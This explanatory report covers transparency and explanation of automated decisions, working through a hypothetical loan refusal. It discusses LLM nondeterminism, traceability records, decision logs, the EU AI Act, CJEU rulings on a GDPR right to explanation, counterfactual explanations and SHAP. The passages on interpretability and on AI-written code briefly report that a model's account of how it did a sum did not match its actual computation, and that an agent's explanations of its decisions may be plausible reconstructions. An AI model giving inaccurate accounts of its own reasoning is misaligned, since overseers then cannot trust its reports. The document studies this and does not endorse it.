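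Most ordinary software keeps about 16 digits, so such differences are tiny. Neural networks often keep only two or three to save time and memory, and they do billions of additions.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes how this affects a language model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

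All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". A tiny numerical difference had changed which token had the highest score, and because each token influences the next, the answers continued to diverge.

Thinking Machines traced the differences between answers to the way a server handles several people's requests together in a batch. Standard software adds the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and that size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations to add the numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The fix made the system slower. In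 a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

If Ana's bank used a language model to assess applications, the outcome of a close case could depend on how busy the server was. Boche and colleagues' formal condition is meant to exclude this kind of outside influence, and engineers can remove it here if they accept a moderate slowdown. Fixing the order of additions makes the result repeatable, but rounding still keeps it from being exact. A different processor or software version may also change the result, so anyone repeating a run needs to know which ones it used. Repeatability also doesn't explain why the model wrote "Queens".

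### Records of how the system came about

Engineers in safety-critical fields have long kept records that connect each part of a program to the reason for it. For its more important classes of software, NASA requires project managers to maintain two-way links between requirements, design, code and tests. A reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it, or a requirement forward to the test that checks it.

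Suppose again that the 3 in Ana's formula is a typing error and the developer meant 1. Reading the code won't reveal this, because 3 is also a valid number. A reviewer who follows the link back to the requirement will find the correct value, 1.

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) applies this idea to accountability. Traceability in Kroll's sense requires that someone can establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that its behaviour makes sense in light of their decisions. Kroll collects demands for traceability from policy documents around the world, turns them into software requirements, and compares those with the tools developers have. He finds that these tools don't yet meet every requirement.

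Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, reach a similar position from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing such a decision generally examines whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right, and the official has no general duty to give reasons. The court asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether the facts were accurate, and whether the official handed the decision over to somebody else. It can answer most of these questions about an automated decision without knowing how the model works, provided that someone kept the right records.

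Cobbe and colleagues therefore divide the life of a system into four stages and twelve steps, each with its own records:

| Stage | Steps | Examples of records for Ana's loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the bank wanted a formula, and its contract with the developer |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past borrowers the developer used, and how it filled in missing incomes |
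| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What the program received and returned for Ana, and what the bank did next |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who checked the system, what they found, and who saw the results |

Engineers already have standard forms for documenting parts of a system. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and how its makers processed it. A model card gives a trained model's intended use and its test results, including results for different groups of people. These forms focus on the data and the model, but Cobbe and colleagues argue that many problems start elsewhere. If the bank bought a formula designed for credit cards and used it for mortgages, the datasheet and model card could both be accurate.

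The records also have to cross between organisations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) draws on a related idea, Singh, Cobbe and Norval's decision provenance. They argue that accountability requires people to follow data through all the connected systems, not just inspect the model. In Ana's case, the bank's engineers can log when the record of the missed payment arrived, but they can't log how the credit-reporting agency matched it to her name.

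Cobbe and colleagues advise engineers against recording everything, because the useful entries get lost among the others, storage is expensive, and a complete record of decisions about people itself threatens their privacy. They want records that are accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person who will ask for them. This is sensible, but engineers have to guess who will ask, and they may leave out a record that a court later wants.

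Record-keeping also changes how people work. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners for *Accountability Capture* (2025) and found that record-keeping was widespread. They also found that internal and external demands conflicted, and that some employees resisted the practices imposed on them. If staff know that an investigator may read their notes, they may write fewer or discuss difficult points by phone.

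### A log that can reconstruct Ana's refusal

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as a design document, from records that come from it as it runs. Only the second kind can establish what happened to Ana, since design documents describe what should happen. Her entry would need at least this:

| What the log holds | Ana's entry | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
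| Application number and time | Her application, with the date and time | Which decision the record concerns |
| Inputs as the program received them | €35,000 and one missed payment | Whether the facts are right |
| Source of each input | Her payslip; the agency's record number, the lender, the date of the missed payment and the personal details that linked it to her | Whether the missed payment is hers |
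| Version of the rule and the software | Weights 2 and 3, threshold 5, program version | Whether the bank used the rule it had approved |
| Score and result | 4, refuse | Whether a recalculation agrees |
| Human involvement | Which loan officer saw the score, what the screen showed, any change | Who made the final decision |
| What followed | The refusal letter, any complaint and correction | Whether the bank put things right |

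An auditor can load the recorded version of the program, enter the recorded inputs and check that the score is again 4. A different score means that either the program did something unexpected or somebody has altered the record. If the score is 4, the calculation was sound and the auditor can turn to the inputs. Running the program again without the disputed payment will confirm that the payment decided the case.

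Leaving out one row can make the rest much less useful. For example, if the log doesn't include the rule's version and the bank changes the weights the following year, nobody could tell which formula the bank used to refuse Ana.

Partnership on AI's *Requirement 9* sets a similar standard for the risk scores that US criminal courts use. It calls for an audit trail that nobody can alter and that defendants, their lawyers and judges can consult, so that an auditor can reproduce one person's score. Engineers can make alterations detectable by calculating a short fingerprint of each entry and storing it with an outside party, because changing the entry later would change its fingerprint. This method can't detect an entry that was already wrong when the program wrote it.

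The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling a system, the provider (roughly, the developer) must document its purpose, design, data and testing, and must keep this technical documentation for ten years. The system must be able to log events automatically, and both provider and deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

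Six months is a short time to keep the log of a loan decision. Ana might discover the false record only when a second bank refuses her a year later, and by then the first bank could have deleted its log unless another law required the bank to keep it. The bank's formula may not fall under the Act, which excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The Act would be more likely to cover a model trained on data about past borrowers.

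### Readable models and large networks

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, call a model transparent when a human can simulate it, explain each of its parts and follow how it reaches a decision. Anyone with a pencil can do all three for Ana's formula. Instead of using a transparent model, engineers can leave the model as it is and use a separate method to explain its decisions afterwards.

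At the other extreme, the Qwen model that answered the question about Feynman uses about 22 billion weights to produce each token. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 700 years to work out a single token by hand.

A bigger obstacle than speed is the lack of functional transparency, a statement of the system's rule at a level people can think about. Creel points out that a computer can already trace every unit in a network and print the results, so no step is hidden, but an expert who read the printout still might not know why the network classified a picture as it did or how much each unit contributed. She also warns against judging a whole model by one path that is easy to follow. For example, a system might instantly refuse an applicant under 18 for a simple reason, which would reveal nothing about how it treats adults.

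Interpretability researchers try to recover such rules from trained networks. In one approach, they train a second network to break the first one's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a programming error. They then map how the features influence one another, and test the map by changing a feature to see whether the answer changes as predicted.

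Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on one of the company's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Experiments like this are much better evidence of how a model reached its answer than the model's own explanation. The researchers also found that the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the standard method of carrying the one.

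The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. By late 2026, interpretability could still recover only parts of a large model's computation. It can show that a model uses a particular concept in a given case, which is sometimes exactly what an investigator needs. It can't turn the network into a list of factors and weights like the bank's, and it can't prove that a factor such as ethnicity has no effect, because the effect may lie in the part nobody has mapped.

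For a loan, the engineer can more simply recommend a readable model in the first place. It might predict repayment slightly less well, and the bank's managers would decide whether to accept that.

### What outsiders get to see

Even a readable model with excellent records is opaque to Ana if the bank doesn't share any of it. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE, covers transparency in autonomous systems, including robots and software such as loan recommendation systems. It treats transparency as owed to particular groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. At level 3, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a given situation.

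A developer can use the standard to write a specification that a tester can check, which is much better than an instruction to "be transparent". But the standard doesn't set one level for everybody, so someone still has to choose a level for each group. A bank could choose level 4 for its loan officers and level 1 for the public.

The same division between engineering and management appears in banking supervision. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes SR 11-7, guidance in which US regulators asked banks to document each model's design choices, data sources and assumptions. The regulators also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent people with enough influence to get a model changed. Engineers can write the documents, but they can't give the critics that influence.

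The companies that build the largest models have recently become less open about them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they make public about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the effects of their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta lost 29 points in a year and Mistral lost 37.

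The fall is partly due to a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time and raised the standard for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent.

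IBM's score is the most useful for separating what engineers can do from what their employers allow. If one company can answer nearly all the questions, technical limits probably don't explain why the others left most of them blank. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* likewise attributes the differences mainly to how much priority each company gives transparency. However, the Index measures what companies disclose, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone understands how the model works. IBM could disclose everything about a large network without knowing why it produced a particular sentence.

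Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download does not guarantee transparency either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both do this, and they scored 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Full release is possible, though, and the report mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

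### When AI writes the code

Structural transparency used to have a fallback when the documents didn't explain a line of code, because a reviewer could often ask the person who wrote it. This is becoming less common. According to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

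At that rate, an engineer who wanted to read everything submitted under their name would have to read every day what used to be about two months of work. They will inevitably approve much of it based on tests and summaries, and a test can catch only the mistakes that a person or program wrote it to check for.

*Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably ask an AI agent to explain its decisions afterwards. The agent will answer, but the answer may be a plausible reconstruction, like the language model's story about carrying the one. The paper proposes tracing code to requirements line by line, whereas most existing tools link a requirement only to a whole module or test. In Ana's case, the line that subtracts 3 for each missed payment would carry a reference to the requirement that calls for it. An AI might cite the wrong requirement or invent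 one, so the references need checking. A program can easily confirm that a requirement exists, but confirming that it justifies the line is harder.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) discusses this last difficulty. Organisations approximate traceability with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent names, which connect one item to another. These records don't show whether the reason for a change was good enough. An AI agent could write the requirement, the code, the test and the note linking them, and a tired engineer could approve all four in a minute. Every link would be intact, even though no person had considered whether Ana should lose 3 points for a missed payment.

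AI could also make good records much easier to produce. Developers often neglect documentation because it is tedious, but an AI agent can write it along with the code, as well as far more tests than a person would have patience for. People can still read the finished code, and the company can keep the instructions it gave the agent, the model version and the reviewer's name. Someone at the bank still has to decide that 3 is the right number and formally approve it.

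## What does the law now require when someone asks for an explanation?

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if an automated system refuses someone credit, they can demand a plain explanation of how it reached that result and which of their personal data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed this in February 2025. An organisation can't satisfy the demand just by handing over its algorithm.

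### The GDPR and the dispute about it

No article of the GDPR is titled "right to explanation". Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

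Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from somebody else, and Article 15 when the person asks.

The GDPR mentions an "explanation" of automated decisions only in Recital 71, which says people should be able to obtain one. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create rights by itself.

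Goodman and Flaxman relied on the phrase "meaningful information". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how inputs relate to predictions, so that someone could find out which features matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to members of a minority.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that explaining how a system works in general is different from explaining one decision. The European Parliament had proposed that the binding text require an explanation of the decision, but negotiators left this in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain, and Article 15 repeats their wording. On this reading, Ana could learn that her bank scores income and missed payments, but not why she failed.

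Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that the binding articles were enough to establish a right to explanation. The information has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who usually has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which the information must at least let people use their other legal rights. They also doubted that general and specific explanations were easy to separate. Ana's case supports this doubt, since her bank's general formula also explains why she was refused.

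### When a score is itself the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, closed most of the gap that Article 22 left when one company calculated a score and another acted on it.

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

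If that were right, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made a decision, and the lender, which had, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies, and the scoring company owes the person meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

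Ana's bank calculates its own score and gets only the record of the missed payment from a credit-reporting agency, so the bank makes the decision and has to explain it. If the bank instead bought a finished score and refused nearly everyone who scored below 5, the company that produced the score would have to explain it. A developer that sees itself only as a supplier can therefore have a legal duty to explain its scores to applicants who have never heard of it.

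### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

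An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. The court enforcing that ruling appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert concluded that it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

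The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the organisation must still explain the system, however complex it is.

The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different to change the decision. The Court did not require this form of explanation.

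It also ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the assessment behind the refusal, if the Austrian court confirmed that they differed. An organisation can't give the customer a favourable score, use a different one for its client and explain only the first.

The judgment settles much of the academic dispute. The Court based the right on Article 15, which is binding, and used Recital 71 to interpret it. It called this "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and its result in the person's case. The reasoning resembles Selbst and Powles's test, because the Court held that the information is mainly meant to let people give their view and contest the decision. The Court also compared translations of the GDPR, in which the word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Polish,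 and treated these meanings as complementary.

Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, but the Court found the right elsewhere in the GDPR.

An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake. The law firm A&O Shearman expects further questions about when and how organisations should consult the authorities, and notes that the procedure adds to the authorities' work.

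### A lawful answer to Ana

Suppose a program refused Ana's loan without a loan officer taking part, and she asks why. These replies would probably fail:

- "You did not reach the required score." Ana learns nothing about the procedure or her data.
- "Our source code is on our website." Ana would have to find a two-term formula among thousands of lines.
- "We gave your financial data appropriate weight." This is no more informative than Dun & Bradstreet's reference to equal weighting.

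A good reply could fit in one paragraph. The bank could explain that its program scores applicants on income and missed payments, and that they need 5 points to pass. Every €5,000 of income adds 1 point, and every missed payment subtracts 3. The bank recorded an income of €35,000 and one missed payment for Ana, so she scored 4. She would have passed with 7 points without the missed payment, or with 5 points if her income had been €40,000.

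This reply contains the whole formula, which is probably fine. The Court objected to sending somebody a complex formula and nothing else, and Ana's formula has only two weights.

The words "actually applied" matter if the program does something that isn't in the formula. If it rounds incomes, for example, an explanation based on the published formula could give Ana the wrong score. The bank therefore has to know what its program does. Boche and colleagues also want the implementation to match the intended rule, but under the Court's standard the bank could explain the rounding instead of removing it.

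The missed payment belongs to someone else, and the explanation alone may not prove that. The Court pointed out that the general right of access to personal data, in a different part of Article 15, lets people check whether their data is correct. That right also covers any available information about where the data came from, so Ana can trace the record to the credit-reporting agency and then demand a correction under Article 16.

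The bank might object that its weights are a trade secret, but the formula is so simple that almost any useful explanation would reveal them. If Ana is told that she scored 4 and would have scored 7 without the missed payment, she can work out that a missed payment subtracts 3 points. The 7 points come from her income of 3.5, so the weight on income must be 2. An authority would have to decide whether keeping the two weights secret justifies giving Ana a vaguer answer.

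### Other rights to an explanation

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to fully automated decisions. It might not have applied if a loan officer had genuinely considered Ana's application and used the score as one piece of evidence among several. Two newer EU laws, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act, cover some of these partly automated decisions. French administrative law covers decisions by public bodies. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the credit law of the 1970s, covers lending.

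| Law | Which decisions? | Who must explain? | What does the person receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | The organisation that made the decision, which can be a scoring company | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The lender | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks |
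| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk AI systems | The deployer | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| French administrative code | Decisions about individuals based on an algorithm | The public body | The data, its sources, the parameters and weights, and how far the algorithm contributed |
| US Regulation B | Refusals and other unfavourable credit decisions | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

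**The Consumer Credit Directive** probably offers Ana the most. Under Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), she has the right to get an explanation, give her own view, and have the bank review both its assessment and its decision. These rights apply whenever automated processing is involved, even if a person makes the final decision. The bank must promptly tell her that it refused her credit, that it used automated processing, and how she can contest the decision. Lenders must also base the assessment on relevant and accurate information, verify that information appropriately, and keep records of it. They may not use social networks as a source or rely only on a person's credit history.

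A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. Ana's rights therefore depend partly on how her country wrote the directive into its own law.

Article 86 of the AI Act, "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making", covers people who believe that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions in which AI assists a human, such as shortlisting job applicants.

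It is hard to say when this right begins. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the main rules on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it already applies.

But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts operators of high-risk systems put on the market before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply in any case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) explains that the exemption can even cover new copies of an old model. An employer that uses an AI recruitment tool from 2025 could therefore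 argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to it yet, and may not for years. That argument looks stronger than the literal reading, because a right that depends on high-risk status is difficult to enforce before the classification rules apply.

**French law** goes further for public bodies. When they base a decision on an algorithm, they must say so in the decision. On request, they must also explain intelligibly what data they used, its source, and the parameters and weights they applied to the person's situation, unless this would reveal legally protected secrets. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation, because officials must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked. If Ana had applied for a public benefit in France instead of a bank loan,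 she could have asked for the weights.

**Regulation B** requires less detail but applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. A US lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons for its decision or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons.

The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 6.4 points for income and lose an average of 1.2 for missed payments. Ana has 7 points for income, 0.6 better than average, but loses 3 for the missed payment, 1.8 worse than average. The missed payment is therefore the principal reason. This method stops the bank from picking whichever true reason it prefers,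 but Ana still wouldn't learn that an income of €40,000 would have been enough.

### Changes to the GDPR and UK law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a looser version of Article 22. That version would have allowed organisations to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

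The member states' first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the institutions adopt a final text, the current articles continue to apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

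The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that allow most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It keeps the stricter conditions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. People can still receive information about a decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest it. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it because the CJEU issued it after the UK left.

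### Does a right to an explanation help people?

Edwards and Veale doubt that individual rights are the best response to opaque algorithms. Most people don't have the time, money or expertise to request an explanation, understand it and act on it. A legal right can therefore leave the work of policing a system to the people least able to do it, while everyone else assumes the problem is solved. Edwards and Veale put more hope in measures that improve systems before anyone complains, such as impact assessments, certification and stronger regulators.

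The court cases give them good evidence. CK won a final ruling in October 2019 over a contract worth €10 a month. By February 2025 she had been through a data protection authority, an enforcement office and three courts, and her case still had to go back to Vienna. OQ complained to the authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. Most people in their position would have found another phone company or lender rather than pursue a case for that long.

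The best reply comes from the CJEU, which reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Ana can't dispute the false record until she knows that it counted against her, and a human reviewer who checked the bank's arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

One person's case can also help others, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment binds courts throughout the EU and later applicants don't have to argue about whether the right exists. Groups can use the GDPR too. Uber drivers, for example, requested their data to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*). The same article describes a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Commission's proposals would weaken employees' data protection rights.

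This reply shows that people often need an explanation to challenge a decision, but it doesn't address Edwards and Veale's concern about people who never ask for one. If a thousand applicants have somebody else's missed payment on file and only Ana complains, her explanation may lead to one correction, and regulators or auditors would have to look for the other 999 errors.

### What builders need to supply

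For developers, the main practical lesson of the 2025 judgment is that technical disclosure is different from explanation. A complete technical record helps an authority judge a trade-secret claim or an expert check a calculation, but Ana needs a short answer in ordinary language, based on that record. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the test is whether she can understand which of her data the organisation used and how.

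The developer of Ana's loan system can prepare by building a tool that drafts such an answer from the decision log and testing the drafts on people who don't work in banking. A scoring company needs the same tool even if it never deals with applicants directly. It is less clear whether anyone can produce an equally reliable answer for a large neural network, but under the Court's ruling the network's complexity would not excuse the bank from giving one.

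## Can a transparent system explain a single decision?

Ana's bank uses a rule so short that anyone who can see it can explain her refusal. If the bank used a large neural network, an expert could inspect every weight and still be unable to tell her why she was refused. An organisation can also explain a decision while keeping its system closed. Boche and colleagues' description of explanation as a direct application of transparency therefore fits small formulas much better than it fits the systems people most want explained.

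### Explaining a decision without opening the system

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) ask what US law expects when it requires a person to explain a decision, and whether software could meet the same standard. They call explanation "distinct from transparency". They argue that explaining a computer's decision doesn't require following every bit through the machine, just as a loan officer can explain a decision without describing the signals passing between neurons.

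For them, an explanation must let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the result. It should answer at least one of three questions, shown here with answers for Ana:

- What were the main factors? Her income and her missed payment.
- Would changing a factor have changed the decision? Yes. Without the missed payment she would have passed.
- Why did two similar cases come out differently? Ben also earns €35,000 but has no missed payments, so he scored 7 and got the loan.

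Someone who can rerun the bank's program with altered applications can answer all three questions without seeing the formula. If changing only an applicant's race changes the result, a court may not need to know anything else about the program.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest building the explanation program separately from the model that makes the decisions. For each applicant, the program produces a simple, readable rule. The rule must match the model's result for that applicant and for slightly altered versions of the application. An auditor can count how often the rule and the model agree, so a regulator could require agreement in a set share of cases.

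This approach only works for factors that somebody has named and recorded. A model can reconstruct a person's age or sex from shopping records, and a tester without data on age or sex can't detect this. Checking for discrimination may therefore mean collecting information that the bank must not use. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the law to allow this collection, but only for testing.

They also concede that verifying a system's stored records may require transparency. Somebody must be able to confirm that the program answering Ana's questions is the one that refused her, though Ana doesn't need to see the system herself.

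### Which counterfactual should Ana get?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the counterfactual explanation in a 2018 law journal article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It is usually defined as the set of inputs closest to the original that would have produced a different decision. A program searches for this set by altering the applicant's details and resubmitting them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that the search takes little computing power and works with any kind of model.

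Ana has two obvious counterfactuals: an income of €40,000, or no missed payment. Which is closer to her actual application?

The bank's formula counts income in tens of thousands of euros, so a €5,000 pay rise is a change of 0.5, while removing one missed payment is a change of 1. The pay rise is closer. If the developer counts income in thousands instead, the pay rise becomes a change of 5 and the missed payment is closer, even though neither Ana nor the bank's rule has changed.

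A program that could change both items by any amount would find an even closer alternative. With the bank's units and straight-line distance, it would recommend an income of about €36,540 and 0.77 missed payments. The developer has to rule out such answers. Developers can also measure each change relative to how much that item usually varies among applicants, so the units no longer matter, but then the answer depends on which applicants they include.

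Ana could use the explanation to seek recourse or to contest the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right and wants to know what to change, while a person contesting it believes it was wrong and wants evidence to overturn it.

"You would have passed with €40,000" is advice about recourse. Ana would find the record that isn't hers if the bank instead told her "You would have passed without the missed payment", although this is poor advice for people who really missed a payment, since they can't undo it. If the bank told every refused applicant the easiest change they could make, Ana would go and ask for a pay rise, and the bank's error would stay on file.

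An explanation that doesn't help someone get a different decision can still help them challenge it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a bank telling a 55-year-old applicant that it would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, but could use the statement in court as evidence of age discrimination.

The bank could give Ana both counterfactuals in two sentences because there are only two factors. With twenty factors, there would be 190 pairs that could change together, as well as single changes and larger combinations, so someone would have to choose which to include. That choice can favour advice, evidence or the bank's convenience, and no measure of distance can determine which should take priority. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) studied how legal experts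 regard explanation methods under the GDPR. Its recommendations to developers cover the choice of an explanation as well as its content and presentation.

### Dividing a score among its factors

Feature attribution is another way to explain a decision. It gives each factor a share of the credit or blame for the result.

A popular method called SHAP adapts the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The simplest version compares Ana with a reference applicant. It replaces the reference applicant's details with Ana's one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. Because the order of the replacements can matter, it averages over every possible order. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for the contribution of factor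 j when there are d factors:

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j added) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of factors that doesn't include j. In the simple version, v(J) is the score of an applicant who has Ana's values for the factors in J and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in J come before j. With two factors there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

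A reference applicant earns €40,000, has no missed payments and scores 8. Ana scores 4. Changing the income to Ana's lowers the score from 8 to 7, and adding her missed payment then lowers it to 4. In the other order, the score goes from 8 to 5 and then to 4. Either way, income contributes −1 and the missed payment −3.

Now compare her with an applicant who earns €30,000, has two missed payments and scores 0:

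| Reference applicant | Reference score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000, no missed payments | 8 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| €30,000, two missed payments | 0 | +1 | +3 | 4 |

Both accounts describe the same refusal, and the arithmetic is right in both, but Ana's payment record is the main thing against her in one and the main thing in her favour in the other.

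SHAP usually averages over many applicants instead of using one, which makes the reference less arbitrary. But somebody still has to decide whether to average over all applicants, only successful ones or only those with a similar job.

The US guidance on Regulation B narrows the choice by suggesting comparison groups. If the comparison group is the people who only just passed, SHAP gives Ana +0.6 for income and −1.8 for missed payments, the same figures as the guidance's method gave.

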